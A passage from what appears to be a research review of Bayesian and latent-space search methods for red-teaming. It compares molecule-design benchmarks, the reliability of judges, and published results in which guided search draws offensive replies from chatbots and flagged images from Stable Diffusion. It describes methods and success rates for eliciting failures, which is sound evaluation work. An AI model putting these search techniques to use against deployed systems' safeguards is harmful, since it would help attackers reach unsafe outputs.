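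This is awkward to apply to red-teaming. Ranking the training inputs requires a score for each of them, so the VAE loses the advantage of learning from unscored data. The formula also needs graded scores. Suppose the judge gives only 0 or 1, and just one of the 10,000 inputs is a failure. Every other input then has a rank of 1, so the failure's weight is proportional to 1/10 and each other input's to 1/11, which makes the failure's weight only 10% higher.

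Even on molecules, the benefit of weighted retraining can be small. Chu and colleagues compared it with a plain latent-space search that also updated its VAE. Across seven tasks scored from 0 to 1, weighted retraining's biggest advantage after 500 queries was 0.04.

### Searching locally

*Local Latent Space Bayesian Optimization over Structured Inputs* (2022) introduced LOL-BO, which restricts the search to a *trust region*, a small box around a good code. In the usual scheme, the box doubles in width after several improvements in a row and halves after several failures to improve, and the search restarts if the box gets too small. The GP then needs to be accurate only inside the box. LOL-BO also trains the encoder jointly with the GP, so that codes move to where their scores are easier to predict. The paper reports improvements of up to 20 times over earlier latent-space methods on six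 benchmarks. *Advancing Bayesian Optimization via Learning Correlated Latent Space* introduced a successor, CoBO, which adds training terms that make distances between codes track differences in score.

After the VAE is retrained, the old codes no longer match their scores. LOL-BO and CoBO deal with this by *recentring*, which means re-encoding old inputs, decoding the new codes and scoring the results. Chu and colleagues found that this used a great many extra queries without improving the best score, yet CoBO made no progress when they left those queries out. The extra queries are easy to overlook. CoBO's paper shows them in two lines of pseudocode, and Chu and colleagues had to look in LOL-BO's published code to confirm them there. Any comparison with random red-teaming must include all of these queries.

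### Making codes decode correctly

Chu and colleagues' own method, InvBO, finds matching codes by *inversion*, which uses only the VAE and so needs no extra queries to the target model. It takes the encoder's code for an input, decodes it and compares the result with the original. It then adjusts the code by gradient descent, for up to 1,000 steps, until the code decodes to the original. In their tests, it found an exactly matching code every time.

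They also prove a bound on the GP's error at any code z′ within a distance δ of the trust region's centre:

|f(z′) − μ(z′)| ≤ c + γL₁ + δ(L₂ + L₃).

Here f(z′) is the true score and μ(z′) is the GP's prediction. The constant c is the gap between the GP's prediction at the centre and the score of the input that the tester encoded there. γ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much that input differs from the output of decoding its latent code. L₁ bounds how steeply the score can change as the input changes, L₂ how steeply the GP's predictions can change across the latent space, and L₃ how steeply the true scores can change across it. The proof adds up the errors from each step between the prediction and the true score. Inversion removes the second term by making γ zero.

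As a rough example for prompts, if the decoder gets one word wrong in a ten-word prompt, γ is 0.1. If that word turns a failure scoring 1 into a refusal scoring 0, L₁ must be at least 10. γL₁ is then at least 1, so the bound allows an error as large as the whole range of scores. Inversion fixes this, but L₃ is still large wherever neighbouring codes decode to prompts that differ by such a word. Even when a failure is matched to the correct code, the GP may therefore be unable to predict the scores of the codes next to it.

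InvBO clearly improved the search on molecules. In one task, based on the drug perindopril and starting from 100 scored molecules, a trust-region search without repairs had a best score of 0.456 after 100 queries and had not improved after 500. With InvBO it reached 0.534, and LOL-BO's score rose from 0.470 to 0.565. Inversion alone raised the score of a plain search with no trust region only from 0.458 to 0.469. These gains aren't quite comparable, because the trust-region searches also used InvBO's new rule for choosing the centre of the trust region.

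Lee, Park and colleagues prevent the mismatch. Their method, NF-BO, replaces the VAE with a *normalising flow*, a network built from invertible steps, so encoding an input and then decoding it always returns the original input. The flow turns each token (a word, part of a word or, here, a piece of a molecule) into a vector of numbers, and decoding picks the token whose vector is most similar. An invertible network can't discard information, so the full code has as many numbers as all the token vectors combined. NF-BO therefore loses the short codes that made latent spaces attractive. To compensate, it searches locally and concentrates its changes on the tokens that most affect the decoded result.

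### Taking the GP out of the latent space

Moss and colleagues take a different route with their method, COWBOYS, which fits the GP to the molecules themselves. The VAE's only job is to propose plausible ones. The GP compares two molecules through m and m′, lists that count their structural features, using the *Tanimoto kernel*

k(m, m′) = m·m′ / (‖m‖² + ‖m′‖² − m·m′),

up to a scaling factor. The value is highest when the counts are identical and zero when the molecules share no features.

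The simplest version would generate molecules from the VAE at random and keep those that the GP predicts will beat the best score so far, f⁺. Very few would pass once the search had made some progress. COWBOYS instead samples codes from

p(z | f(z) > f⁺) ∝ Pr[f(z) > f⁺] × p(z).

COWBOYS scores each latent code by multiplying the probability of improvement, which the GP calculates from the decoded molecule, by the code's probability density under the VAE's prior. The sampler therefore favours codes that are both promising and plausible. It starts from a good code and makes a series of random changes, always keeping a change that raises the product and sometimes keeping one that lowers it. This also removes the need for a search box, whose shape causes problems. COWBOYS always uses the most likely decoding of a code, which removes the decoder's randomness.

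Two of Moss and colleagues' follow-up tests separate the causes of poor predictions. When they kept the sampler but moved the GP from the molecules back to the latent space, the average score was lower on 20 of 25 molecule tasks and higher on three, though many of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. When they kept the GP on the molecules but sampled the final decoding at random, results got significantly worse on 10 of the 25 tasks. They suggest this is because the molecule they tested was no longer the one the GP had predicted would score well.

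On six tasks with 100 starting molecules and 500 queries, COWBOYS improved faster than methods that retrained their VAEs, and only InvBO sometimes matched it. COWBOYS can't yet handle budgets of tens of thousands of queries because its exact GP becomes too slow.

### What the benchmarks found

In the comparisons so far, researchers were testing their own methods. González-Duque and colleagues ran a broader benchmark of existing methods on 25 molecule-design tasks. They trained two VAEs, one with 2 latent dimensions and one with 128. Most searches began with the same 10 scored codes and had up to 100 queries in the small space and 300 in the large one. The reported results are averages over three runs. To combine the tasks, they scaled the scores on each task so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1, then added up the scaled scores.

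Its strongest method in 128 dimensions was CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws a batch of codes from a normal distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them. CMA-ES scored 21.2. The best Bayesian method, SAASBO, which assumes that only a few dimensions matter, scored 20.4, a difference well within the variation between runs. Plain Bayesian optimisation scored 12.0, even with the improved length-scale settings meant to make it work in many dimensions.

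Moss and colleagues later reran the benchmark because the original VAE reconstructed molecules rather poorly. They kept the 128 dimensions, 10 starting molecules and 300 queries, but used a more expressive VAE and did five runs. They left out SAASBO and plain Bayesian optimisation. The table's last column shows their published averages with the original scaling applied.

| Method | 2 dimensions, 100 queries | 128 dimensions, 300 queries | 128 dimensions, 300 queries, better VAE |
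|---|---|---|---|
| COWBOYS | – | – | 22.7 |
| CMA-ES | 17.3 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| SAASBO | 19.2 | 20.4 | – |
| TuRBO (trust regions) | 14.5 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.7 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| Plain Bayesian optimisation | 19.5 | 12.0 | – |
| Hill climbing | 12.4 | 10.9 | 19.3 |
| RandomLineBO | 19.5 | 5.8 | 20.9 |

The totals depend on which methods were included, so they are comparable only within a column. In the 128-dimensional column, the methods' totals range from 5.8 to 21.2 with the original VAE, but only from 18.8 to 22.7 with the better one. RandomLineBO, a Bayesian method that searches along one random line at a time, rose from last place to second. On a task based on the drug ranolazine, its average score rose from 0.07 to 0.632, while that of CMA-ES rose only from 0.59 to 0.625. A good VAE seems to matter at least as much as a good search method, although the newer benchmark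 software may account for some of these changes.

The number of dimensions also matters. In the 2-dimensional space, plain Bayesian optimisation tied for first place. Its raw score was higher there than in 128 dimensions on 16 of the 25 tasks, even though it had only a third as many queries. A 2-dimensional code can't describe a molecule in much detail, but the GP could at least learn something from the few scores it had.

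Searching learned codes still worked far better than searching molecule strings directly. Two Bayesian methods that searched the strings scored 4.0 and 1.6 in the original 128-dimensional comparison. One ran out of memory and the other hit a 24-hour limit. Both also lacked the VAE's prior knowledge of what molecules look like, which González-Duque and colleagues give as the expected reason for the gap.

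Bayesian optimisation with an ordinary VAE performs poorly even with a larger budget. Lee, Park and colleagues tested 26 methods on a related benchmark of 23 tasks, with 10,000 scored molecules per task, and added up each method's best score on each task. Bayesian optimisation with an ordinary VAE got 11.4 and ranked 17th. A genetic algorithm got 16.2, and a Bayesian method without a VAE got 15.3. NF-BO ranked first with 18.1, and both its exact decoding and its way of choosing which tokens to change contributed to that score.

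None of these results includes random search, the baseline that matters most here. *In-Context Learning for Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (Vu, Lähdesmäki and Martinelli, 2026) compares random search in the latent space with seven other methods on eight molecule tasks. Each task had 100 random starting molecules and ten runs, and the methods were ranked from 1 (best) to 8 in each run. Random search had an average rank of 6.25, compared with 5.86 for plain latent-space Bayesian optimisation, 5.90 for LOL-BO and 6.34 for CoBO, so none of the three did much better than random search.

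InvBO and NF-BO, the two methods in the comparison designed to make codes decode correctly, ranked far better, at 2.88 and 2.96. That supports the view that mismatched codes were a large part of the problem, but they can't have been all of it, because replacing the GP helped about as much. TabPFN-3, a neural network trained on huge numbers of synthetic tables to make predictions from small tables of data, ranked 2.94 as a drop-in surrogate. Vu and colleagues' own LILBO, a version with extra training on molecule tasks, came first at 2.64. Ranks don't show how large the differences in score were, and the gaps among these four are small compared with the variation between runs.

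### What carries over to failure search

The causes of poor prediction should also apply to prompts and images, since they come from the VAE and not from chemistry. The effects may differ in size, because a chatbot's scores are noisier than those in the molecule benchmarks and may mostly be zero. On one benchmark task every method scored zero, which may be the closest parallel to a rare failure. The benchmarks also reward only the best result, so the ranking of methods could change for a red-teamer who wants many different failures.

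COWBOYS depends on a good way to compare inputs directly, which chemists have but red-teamers mostly lack. Moss and colleagues suggest kernels for strings and computer code, but surface similarity can mislead. For example, "how do I pick a lock" and "how do I pick a lawyer" share five of their six words, so the Tanimoto formula applied to word counts gives them a similarity of 5/7, or 0.71. A cautious chatbot might refuse the first and answer the second. Moss and colleagues tested a damaged kernel by randomly deleting features of the molecules. Deleting 10% of the features hurt results significantly on 3 of 25 tasks, and deleting half did so on 8. These results suggest that the method tolerates some random errors, but a text kernel would make systematic ones by giving too little weight to the word that determines whether the chatbot refuses.

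Some repairs are easy enough to use anyway. A tester can always take the most likely decoding, though this reduces variety, and can encode known failures and check that they decode correctly before using any queries on the search. Retraining is harder to justify. Tripp and colleagues argue that it often costs very little compared with a single laboratory experiment, but with a chatbot the same computing time might be enough to run a great many random queries.

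Maus, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Composite Latent Space Bayesian Optimization*, avoid reconstruction. Their method, JoCo, trains one encoder for the inputs and another for the target model's outputs, along with GPs that predict the compressed output from the compressed input and the score from the compressed output. The encoders only have to keep what helps predict the score. JoCo needs no large collection of inputs for pretraining, and it learns from the whole output, which contains far more information than the judge's score. It needs no decoder because it picks candidates in the original input space and uses the codes only for prediction. Maus and colleagues compared JoCo with existing methods, including random sampling and CMA-ES, on text models, image models and engineering problems, and report that it did better overall.

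## When can a guided search need fewer queries than random sampling?

A guided search saves queries only if its early results help predict where the failures are. This requires that the score start rising before the search reaches a failure, that failures resemble one another, and that most outputs the judge scores highly be real failures. If one of these conditions isn't met, a guided search may do no better than random sampling, and with a poor judge it can do worse.

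### The score must rise before the threshold

Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100,000 inputs and the judge answers only yes or no. A tester who starts with 300 random queries has a 0.3% chance of including a failure, so the surrogate almost always starts from 300 zeros. The GP's predicted score, **k**ᵀK⁻¹**y**, is then zero for every untested code, because **y** is all zeros. Only the uncertainty differs between codes, so the acquisition function favours codes far from the tested ones, which spreads the queries out but doesn't aim them at failures. Fitting the length scale in the usual way makes this worse, because 300 identical scores are most probable under the longest length scale available, and the GP then models the whole space as flat.

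The molecule benchmarks contain a close parallel, a task called valsartan_smarts after a blood-pressure drug. *GuacaMol* (2018) defines its score as a geometric mean of four parts,

score = (m · a · b · c)^(1/4),

where m is 1 if the molecule contains a particular chemical pattern and 0 if it doesn't. The other parts run from 0 to 1 and measure how close the molecule's fat solubility, polar surface area and complexity come to target values. Without the pattern the product is zero, so a molecule one atom short of it scores the same as a hopeless one.

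High scores on this task are about as rare as the failures in the example. For ZINC 250k, a public collection of about 250,000 molecules, *MT-Mol* (2025) reports a mean score of 0.000, a standard deviation of 0.001 and a maximum of 0.320. At most six of the molecules, or about 1 in 40,000, can therefore score 0.3 or more.

Every method that González-Duque and colleagues and Moss and colleagues benchmarked scored zero on valsartan_smarts, with budgets of up to 300 queries. Far larger budgets help only a little. *Genetic-guided GFlowNets for Sample Efficient Molecular Optimization* (2024) compares seven methods over five runs of 10,000 queries each. Four of them, including one that uses a GP, scored 0.000 in every run. The averages and standard deviations for the other three are consistent with one successful run and four failed ones. The best, REINVENT, averaged 0.182, which would mean about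 0.91 in its one successful run. The hard part was finding a first non-zero score. After that, the search must have improved quickly, because this measure averages the score over the whole run.

*Leveraging Partial SMILES Validation Scheme for Enhanced Drug Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles zero scores by sampling from a pretrained generator until one molecule scores above 0.01, and only then starts to optimise. The first hit therefore comes, in effect, from unguided sampling. If a model failed on 1 in 100,000 queries, this stage alone would take 100,000 queries on average.

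A guided search can need far fewer queries than random sampling when the score gives partial credit. González-Duque and colleagues also tested artificial puzzles called Ehrlich functions, in which a sequence of letters must contain a hidden pattern and the score rises as more of the pattern is matched. The smallest puzzle has five-letter sequences, an alphabet of 20 letters and a four-letter pattern. A random sequence would contain the pattern about once in 160,000 tries, or once in 80,000 if the pattern fits in two positions. A simple method that randomly changes the best sequence so far and keeps any improvements solved the puzzle within 300 queries in all five runs.

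A five-letter sequence allows 95 single-letter changes. If all four pattern letters are missing, four of those changes help at first, then three, two and one as each letter is found. The expected number of queries is therefore about 95/4 + 95/3 + 95/2 + 95, or roughly 200. The waiting times add up in this way only because the score gives partial credit for each letter; without it, the odds against each letter would multiply. The rising score mattered more than the surrogate. In the same test, the simple method achieved a perfect score of 1, while the Bayesian methods, which worked on the sequences without a VAE, averaged between 0.55 and 0.95.

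Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of queries a search needs. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 a budget of 210 queries on each of 23 molecule tasks. Its ten best molecules scored 0.596 on average, about the same as the 0.590 scored by a specialist generator trained on a large collection of molecules. On four selected tasks, most of the other methods needed at least three times as many queries to match it. Some of that efficiency may come from memorisation. *SEISMO* (2026), which tests a language-model optimiser with and without a description of the task, warns that these tasks and their solutions may be in the models' training data.

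Hu and colleagues saw clearer signs of this with well-known mathematical test functions. After they disguised the functions by flipping, reordering and stretching the axes and rescaling the output, Claude Opus 5 still solved the simple ones but no longer reached the exact optimum of the harder ones. A language model trained on descriptions of many jailbreaks may have a similar advantage in red-teaming, but mainly for kinds of failure that people have already described.

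### Where graded scores come from, and when they mislead

The simplest way to give partial credit for replies that nearly fail is to record the judge's score as well as its verdict. With the classifier that Lee and colleagues used, a reply that scores above 0 is a failure, so one that scores −0.1 is closer to failing than one that scores −0.9.

A tester who can see the target model's output probabilities can also score a prompt by how probable a harmful reply is, even if the model never produces one. A change of wording that raises this probability from one in a billion to one in a million is a large step on a logarithmic scale, though no practical amount of sampling would reveal it. Many commercial models don't expose the probabilities this requires.

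Testers without that access can repeat each prompt and score it by how often it succeeds. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, ran each of 384 attacks 50 times against OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then picked pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates, and had a language model use the contrast to improve the attack generator's instructions. This raised the average success rate more than the same procedure did with one try per attack.

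Computing the scores took 19,200 queries, close to Lee and colleagues' entire budget of 20,000. The single-try version used the same attacks and didn't use the saved queries to try new ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether trying each attack 50 times is better than trying 50 times as many attacks once each. Repetition also stops being informative when successes are very rare, because an attack that works once in 1,000 tries has a 95% chance of scoring zero after 50 repeats, the same score as an attack that never works.

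A graded score also has to rise as the search gets closer to a failure. Suppose the valsartan_smarts score were the ordinary average of its four parts. A molecule with three perfect properties and no pattern would then score 0.75 instead of zero, and a search that followed this score would collect molecules with the right properties but might never find the pattern. Similarly, if a judge gave some credit to any chatbot reply that mentions weapons, a refusal that names the weapon would outscore small talk, and the search would drift towards blunt requests that the model always refuses.

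Some misleading scores are still partly useful. Lee and colleagues found that the offensiveness of a test message correlated with the offensiveness of the chatbot's reply, with coefficients of 0.24 to 0.46 across four pools. Scoring the message therefore gives a tester a hint about the reply without querying the chatbot. But relying on this score alone would steer the search away from polite messages that draw offensive replies, which are arguably the more worrying failures.

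### Failures must resemble one another

Suppose a pool of 100,000 prompts consists of 500 groups of 200 similar prompts, and 100 of the prompts cause failures. In a clustered pool, those 100 prompts make up half of one group, while in an isolated pool they are scattered at random. The judge labels each prompt only as causing a failure or not. The guided search draws prompts at random until it finds a failure, tests the rest of that prompt's group, and then goes back to drawing at random.

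| Search | Average queries to the first failure | Average queries to all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, either pool | 990 | 99,000 |
| Guided, clustered pool | 990 | 1,190 |
| Guided, isolated pool | 990 | 99,000 |

Clustering cuts the number of queries needed to find all the failures by a factor of about 83, but it doesn't help this search find the first one. A tester who took one prompt from each group in turn would do slightly better in the clustered pool, reaching the first failure after about 750 queries. So with a yes/no judge, guidance helps much more in finding many failures than in finding a single counterexample.

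In the isolated pool, no rule for choosing queries can beat random choice. Suppose a pool has N inputs, K of them failures, and every arrangement of the failures is equally likely. After n queries that have found k failures, each untested input fails with the same probability,

(K − k) / (N − n).

Any input a rule picks next is therefore as likely to be a failure as a random pick. After n queries, every rule has found nK/N failures on average. Mathematicians call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems.

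The GP formulas give the same answer. If scores at different inputs are unrelated, the kernel value between any two of them is zero, so **k** is a list of zeros. The predicted score is then 0 and the uncertainty is 1 at every untested code, so the acquisition function has the same value at all of them.

Real failures are probably not quite so scattered, so the benefit of a guided search depends on how closely the score follows similarity. For attack prompts, an experiment by Freenor and colleagues suggests that the score follows similarity only partly. Their method needs pairs of attacks with similar embeddings but very different success rates, and they found enough such pairs for it to work.

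A tester can check this condition before committing the budget by fitting the surrogate to most of the starting scores and predicting the rest. If the predictions are no better than guessing the average score every time, the search will amount to random sampling with extra computation. The check is less informative when failures are rare, because nearly all the starting scores will lie below the threshold, and a surrogate that predicts those well may still be wrong about where the failures are.

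Even when similar candidates have similar scores, using that similarity to guide the search narrows it. Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Budgeted Molecular Optimization with Short-Term Graph Memory*, placed a neural-network surrogate between a molecule generator called GenMol and the scoring function, so that only the most promising proposals used queries. Scores rose, but on one task the diversity of the best 100 molecules fell from 0.815 to 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing proposals partly at random, with better odds for those the surrogate rated highly, kept diversity at 0.620.

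### The judge must be right about rare events

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 random queries on a model with a true failure rate of 0.1%. The judge catches 90% of real failures (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 real failures and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless outputs. Of these 109 flags, 9 are real, or about 8%. A tester who didn't check them would report a failure rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true one.

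In general, with a true failure rate p, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are real is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The same judge does much worse as failures become rarer.

| True failure rate | Real failures flagged in 10,000 queries | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
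| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | 100 | 0.09% |

For half the flags to be real at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the judge could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless output in 110,000.

A guided search can improve these odds. If it reaches a region where 20% of inputs cause failures, and the judge's error rates stay the same, 96% of the flags there will be real. But those rates may change, because judges tend to repeat the same mistakes. For example, a classifier might flag replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and prompts about the history of propaganda might produce many such replies. The surrogate is fitted only to the judge's scores, so it can't distinguish these prompts from real failures. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, the first flag is a false alarm 92% of the time, so the search will probably start from a mistake. If it then settles on prompts that the judge wrongly flags half the time,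 it could report thousands of failures without finding a real one, while appearing to find them more than 40 times as often as random testing.

The same thing happens with graded scores. Suppose each score is the sum of the output's true harm and an independent error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations h and e. If an output scores t above the average, then on average the error accounts for

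t · e² / (h² + e²)

of that excess. With h = 0.1 and e = 0.2, it accounts for 80%. When nearly all outputs are harmless, true harm varies little, so the highest scores consist mostly of error. Searching harder for high scores means selecting harder for errors too.

If a language-model judge gives different scores for the same output, averaging several ratings removes much of the error. If it makes the same mistake every time, the tester needs a different judge. In the example with 109 flags, a second judge with the same error rates but independent mistakes would confirm about 8 of the real failures and only 1 of the false alarms, so 89% of the confirmed flags would be real. If the second judge repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, only 14% would be real. Two judges built on similar models may well share mistakes. Freenor and colleagues used GPT-4o as the attack generator, the target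 and the judge, so any weakness in that model could affect all three. The search should not use the second judge's scores, because maximising both scores will favour outputs that both judges get wrong.

Lee and colleagues suggest raising the judge's threshold or using human reviewers. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the sensitivity to 60%. The tester then gets 6 real failures and 10 false alarms instead of 9 and 100, so a much larger share of the flags is real. A higher threshold works when the judge's errors are mostly borderline cases, but not when the judge is confidently wrong. People can check 109 flags in an afternoon, and if a guided search produces thousands, they can check a random sample to estimate how many are real. Lee and colleagues also propose using a limited number of human ratings during the search, which could correct the surrogate before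 the search uses up its queries in the wrong region.

If the judge scores a real failure as harmless, the surrogate lowers its predictions for similar inputs, and the search may avoid that area from then on. Random sampling would continue to sample that area at the usual rate.

### What makes a comparison fair

Even a search that meets all three conditions can look much better than it is if some of its queries go uncounted. For example, *GraphXForm* (2024) lists scores on valsartan_smarts of 0.978 for SMILES LSTM, a neural network that writes molecules, and 0.990 for Graph GA, a genetic algorithm. In *Test-Time Training Scaling Laws for Chemical Exploration in Drug Design* (2025), which caps the budget at 10,000 molecules, both score 0.03. The earlier benchmark had no cap. According to *GuacaMol*, SMILES LSTM generated 8,192 molecules in each of 20 rounds, or 163,840 in all. Graph GA started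 from the 100 best molecules in a dataset, and finding them required scoring the whole dataset.

The total should therefore include starting queries and any historical results the search uses. González-Duque and colleagues found that published studies began with between zero and more than 1,000 scored inputs, and that budgets also varied for the same types of task. *Beyond Drug Discovery* (2026) lists GenMol at 0.82 on valsartan_smarts and REINVENT at 0.18, but Yang and colleagues point out that GenMol's published version starts from the 100 molecules that the scoring function had already ranked highest. If a red-teaming surrogate starts with results from an earlier version of the target model, the baseline should have them too, and could begin by rerunning the old failures.

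The random baseline should draw from the same pool or the same decoder as the guided search. Across five of Lee and colleagues' pools, changing only the pool changed a chatbot's failure rate under random sampling by a factor of up to about 30. A VAE trained on known jailbreaks could give a guided search a similar advantage over random everyday prompts. Decoding random codes with that VAE would show how much of the advantage came from the training data. A simple guided method, such as making random changes to the best input so far, is also worth including because it did so well on the Ehrlich puzzle.

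Query counts can also hide other costs. If each query costs c, including the judge, and the guided search has a fixed cost F for training and computation, it saves money only when

F < c × (random queries − guided queries).

Suppose random sampling needs 100,000 queries and a guided search needs 10,000. If a query costs one cent, the guided search saves money only if its added cost, F, is below $900. If people judge the outputs at a dollar each, the limit rises to about $90,000. Yang and colleagues count only calls to the scoring function, which makes sense when each call represents a laboratory test. In *SEISMO*, by contrast, the scoring functions take milliseconds, and the main cost is running the language model that conducts the search.

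A fair comparison has to include every run, even those that found nothing and those used to tune the settings. REINVENT succeeded on valsartan_smarts in only one of five runs, which had a combined budget of 50,000 queries. Its average score was 0.182, but reporting only the best run would have given 0.91. When most runs find nothing, the share of runs that found a failure is more informative than the average score.

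Yang and colleagues' experiment comes close to a fair design, because it compares the same generators with and without a surrogate on the same number of queries. They left valsartan_smarts out of the averages because the result depended heavily on whether a run happened to find the pattern. On the other 22 tasks, the surrogate improved all four generators at 1,000 queries, and raised GenMol's average from 0.542 to 0.613. At 10,000 queries, it no longer improved the final scores of REINVENT and Graph-GA, which already make strong use of earlier scores to choose what to propose, so the surrogate had less to add. However, for those two generators, the version with the surrogate also went through about twice as many rounds of proposals and updates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better choices from that of more frequent updating.

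## Does it find more failures in language models?

In published tests, guided search has usually found about 1.5 to 13 times as many failures in language models as random testing with the same number of queries. Most of these tests chose inputs from a fixed pool or had a language model write new ones, rather than decoding them from a latent space, and none involved very rare failures. In several tests, a simple ranking of the pool did at least as well as a Gaussian process (GP).

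### Choosing from a fixed pool

The founding study is by Lee and colleagues, who call their method *Bayesian red teaming*. It searches a pool of messages, starting with 50 chosen at random and then picking ten at a time. To save computing time, it fits the GP to no more than 1,000 past results, chosen to be as varied as possible.

Two changes adapt expected improvement to a search for many failures. The first caps the score to beat at the failure threshold, so a likely failure still counts as an improvement even if the search has already found a worse one. The second replaces the judge's score f(u) for a message u with

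f(u) − λS(u),

where S(u) measures how much wording the failures found so far would share if u joined them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method raises λ by 1% at each step when the failures are too alike, and lowers it again when they are more varied than necessary. Calculating S takes no queries because it depends only on the messages.

The main target was BlenderBot-3B, with 20,000 queries for each of five pools. The table shows the percentage of queries that caused a failure.

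| Pool | Messages | Random | GP | Ranking by offensiveness | GP plus offensiveness | GP with word edits | Best possible without edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (machine-written) | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 39.1 | about 40 |
| OPT-66B (machine-written) | 500,000 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 70.8 | 100 |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 44.0 | about 6 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 41.3 | about 9 |
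| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 | about 79 |

The GP beat random testing on every pool. Random testing would need about 260,000 queries to match the roughly 2,060 failures the GP found in the Bloom pool. The GP saved far fewer queries on Bot Adversarial Dialogue, where random testing could match it in about 40,000.

The last column follows from the size of each pool and its random failure rate. If 1.1% of ConvAI2's 116,000 messages cause failures, the pool contains about 1,280 failures, so even a perfect search would succeed on only 6% of 20,000 queries. The GP found about 860 failures, or two thirds of the total, by testing 17% of the pool. Its 4.3% success rate was therefore a good result. In the larger Bloom pool, it found about a quarter of the failures.

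Huang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a smaller test on a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted wrong answers as failures, using questions from StrategyQA (yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Each answer scored 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, so there were no intermediate scores to guide the GP towards its first failure.

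*ProEval*, their method, reduces this problem by learning from other models' results. If N other models have already answered the same questions, the GP can take its kernel directly from their scores:

Σ = (Y − **m**)(Y − **m**)ᵀ / (N − 1),

where Y has a row of scores for each question and **m** holds each question's average. Two questions that the same models get wrong have a high covariance, so a wrong answer to one raises the predicted score of the other. This is useful only if models share weaknesses, and the scores of every pair of models that Huang and colleagues compared on two benchmarks were positively correlated. For questions without such a history, *ProEval* uses embeddings, and a small neural network trained on other models' results can adjust them. The failure searches used embeddings, both with and without this network.

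*ProEval* then chooses the question with the highest value of

α(x) = σ²(x) if μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ h, and 0 otherwise.

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the GP's prediction and uncertainty, h is the failure threshold and β controls how cautious the rule is. Suppose h is 0.5 and three questions have predictions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. With β = 0, only the first two qualify, and the rule picks the second because its prediction is less certain. With β = 1, the third also qualifies, and the rule picks it because it is the least certain of the three. The rule therefore looks for probable failures where the GP is still uncertain.

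With 100 queries, this search found failures at a rate of 48.0% on StrategyQA, compared with 17.3% for random selection, and 30.0% on GSM8K, compared with 7.0%. It found its first failure after three or four queries on average, while random selection took 9 to 12. Adding the trained network didn't help, as the rates with it were 46.0% and 28.0%.

*ProEval* searches for individual questions, but the same approach can choose broader areas to test. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a language model write a list of capabilities and uses a Gaussian process over their embeddings to decide which to test next. The method is meant to map a model's performance across the list, so it doesn't concentrate on failures.

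### A simpler rule that sometimes wins

For the offensiveness ranking in the table, a classifier rates how offensive each message in the pool is, and the tester sends the 20,000 highest-rated. The chatbot's replies play no part in the selection. On the OPT-66B pool, this gave a failure rate of 41.5%, compared with 11.4% for the GP. The ranking also beat the GP on ConvAI2 and Bot Adversarial Dialogue. Rating a whole pool takes up to a million runs of the classifier, but each run takes little compute.

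Lee and colleagues also gave the classifier's rating to the GP as an extra input. On the OPT-66B pool the combination reached 52.5%, well above either method alone. On ConvAI2 it tied with the plain ranking at 4.8%, and on Bot Adversarial Dialogue it was only 0.3 points ahead. The tie is partly a ceiling effect, since both methods had found about three quarters of ConvAI2's failures.

How far the GP falls behind also depends on the target. With another chatbot, GODEL-large, as the target, the GP's choices from the same OPT-66B pool caused failures 40.8% of the time, close to the ranking's 44.9%.

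The ranking probably succeeds in these chatbot tests partly because the judge scores the message and the reply together, so an offensive message can raise the score even if the reply is harmless. In a separate experiment, GPT-3 continued the opening words of a text, and the judge scored only the continuation. With 10,000 queries, the ranking produced toxic text only 24.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for random selection and 50.6% for the GP. This fits the explanation, although the prompts and the judge were also different.

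Lee and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they first removed the offensive messages from two pools. The random failure rate against BlenderBot-3B then fell to 0.6% for Bloom and 0.8% for ConvAI2. On the filtered Bloom pool, the GP with the extra input reached 6.4%, about twice the ranking's 3.1%. On ConvAI2 the two tied again, at 3.4%. The paper gives no result for the plain GP on these pools, so it is unclear how well it can find inoffensive messages that draw offensive replies.

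They also tested two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with 5,000 queries from Bot Adversarial Dialogue.

| Search | Marv | Friend chat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.5% | 10.7% |
| GP | 76.3% | 40.4% |
| Ranking by offensiveness | 85.4% | 40.8% |
| GP plus offensiveness | 88.1% | 52.5% |

Marv is instructed to be sarcastic, which may explain why more than a third of random messages drew an offensive reply. On both chatbots the GP did far better than random testing, but the ranking did at least as well as the GP. A tester who compared the GP only with random testing would credit it with gains that a much simpler method can also achieve.

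An appendix applies the method to the image generator Stable Diffusion, using a pool of 79,000 prompts. The generator's own safety filter flagged 5.5% of images under random prompt selection and 27.6% with the GP.

### Searching beyond the pool

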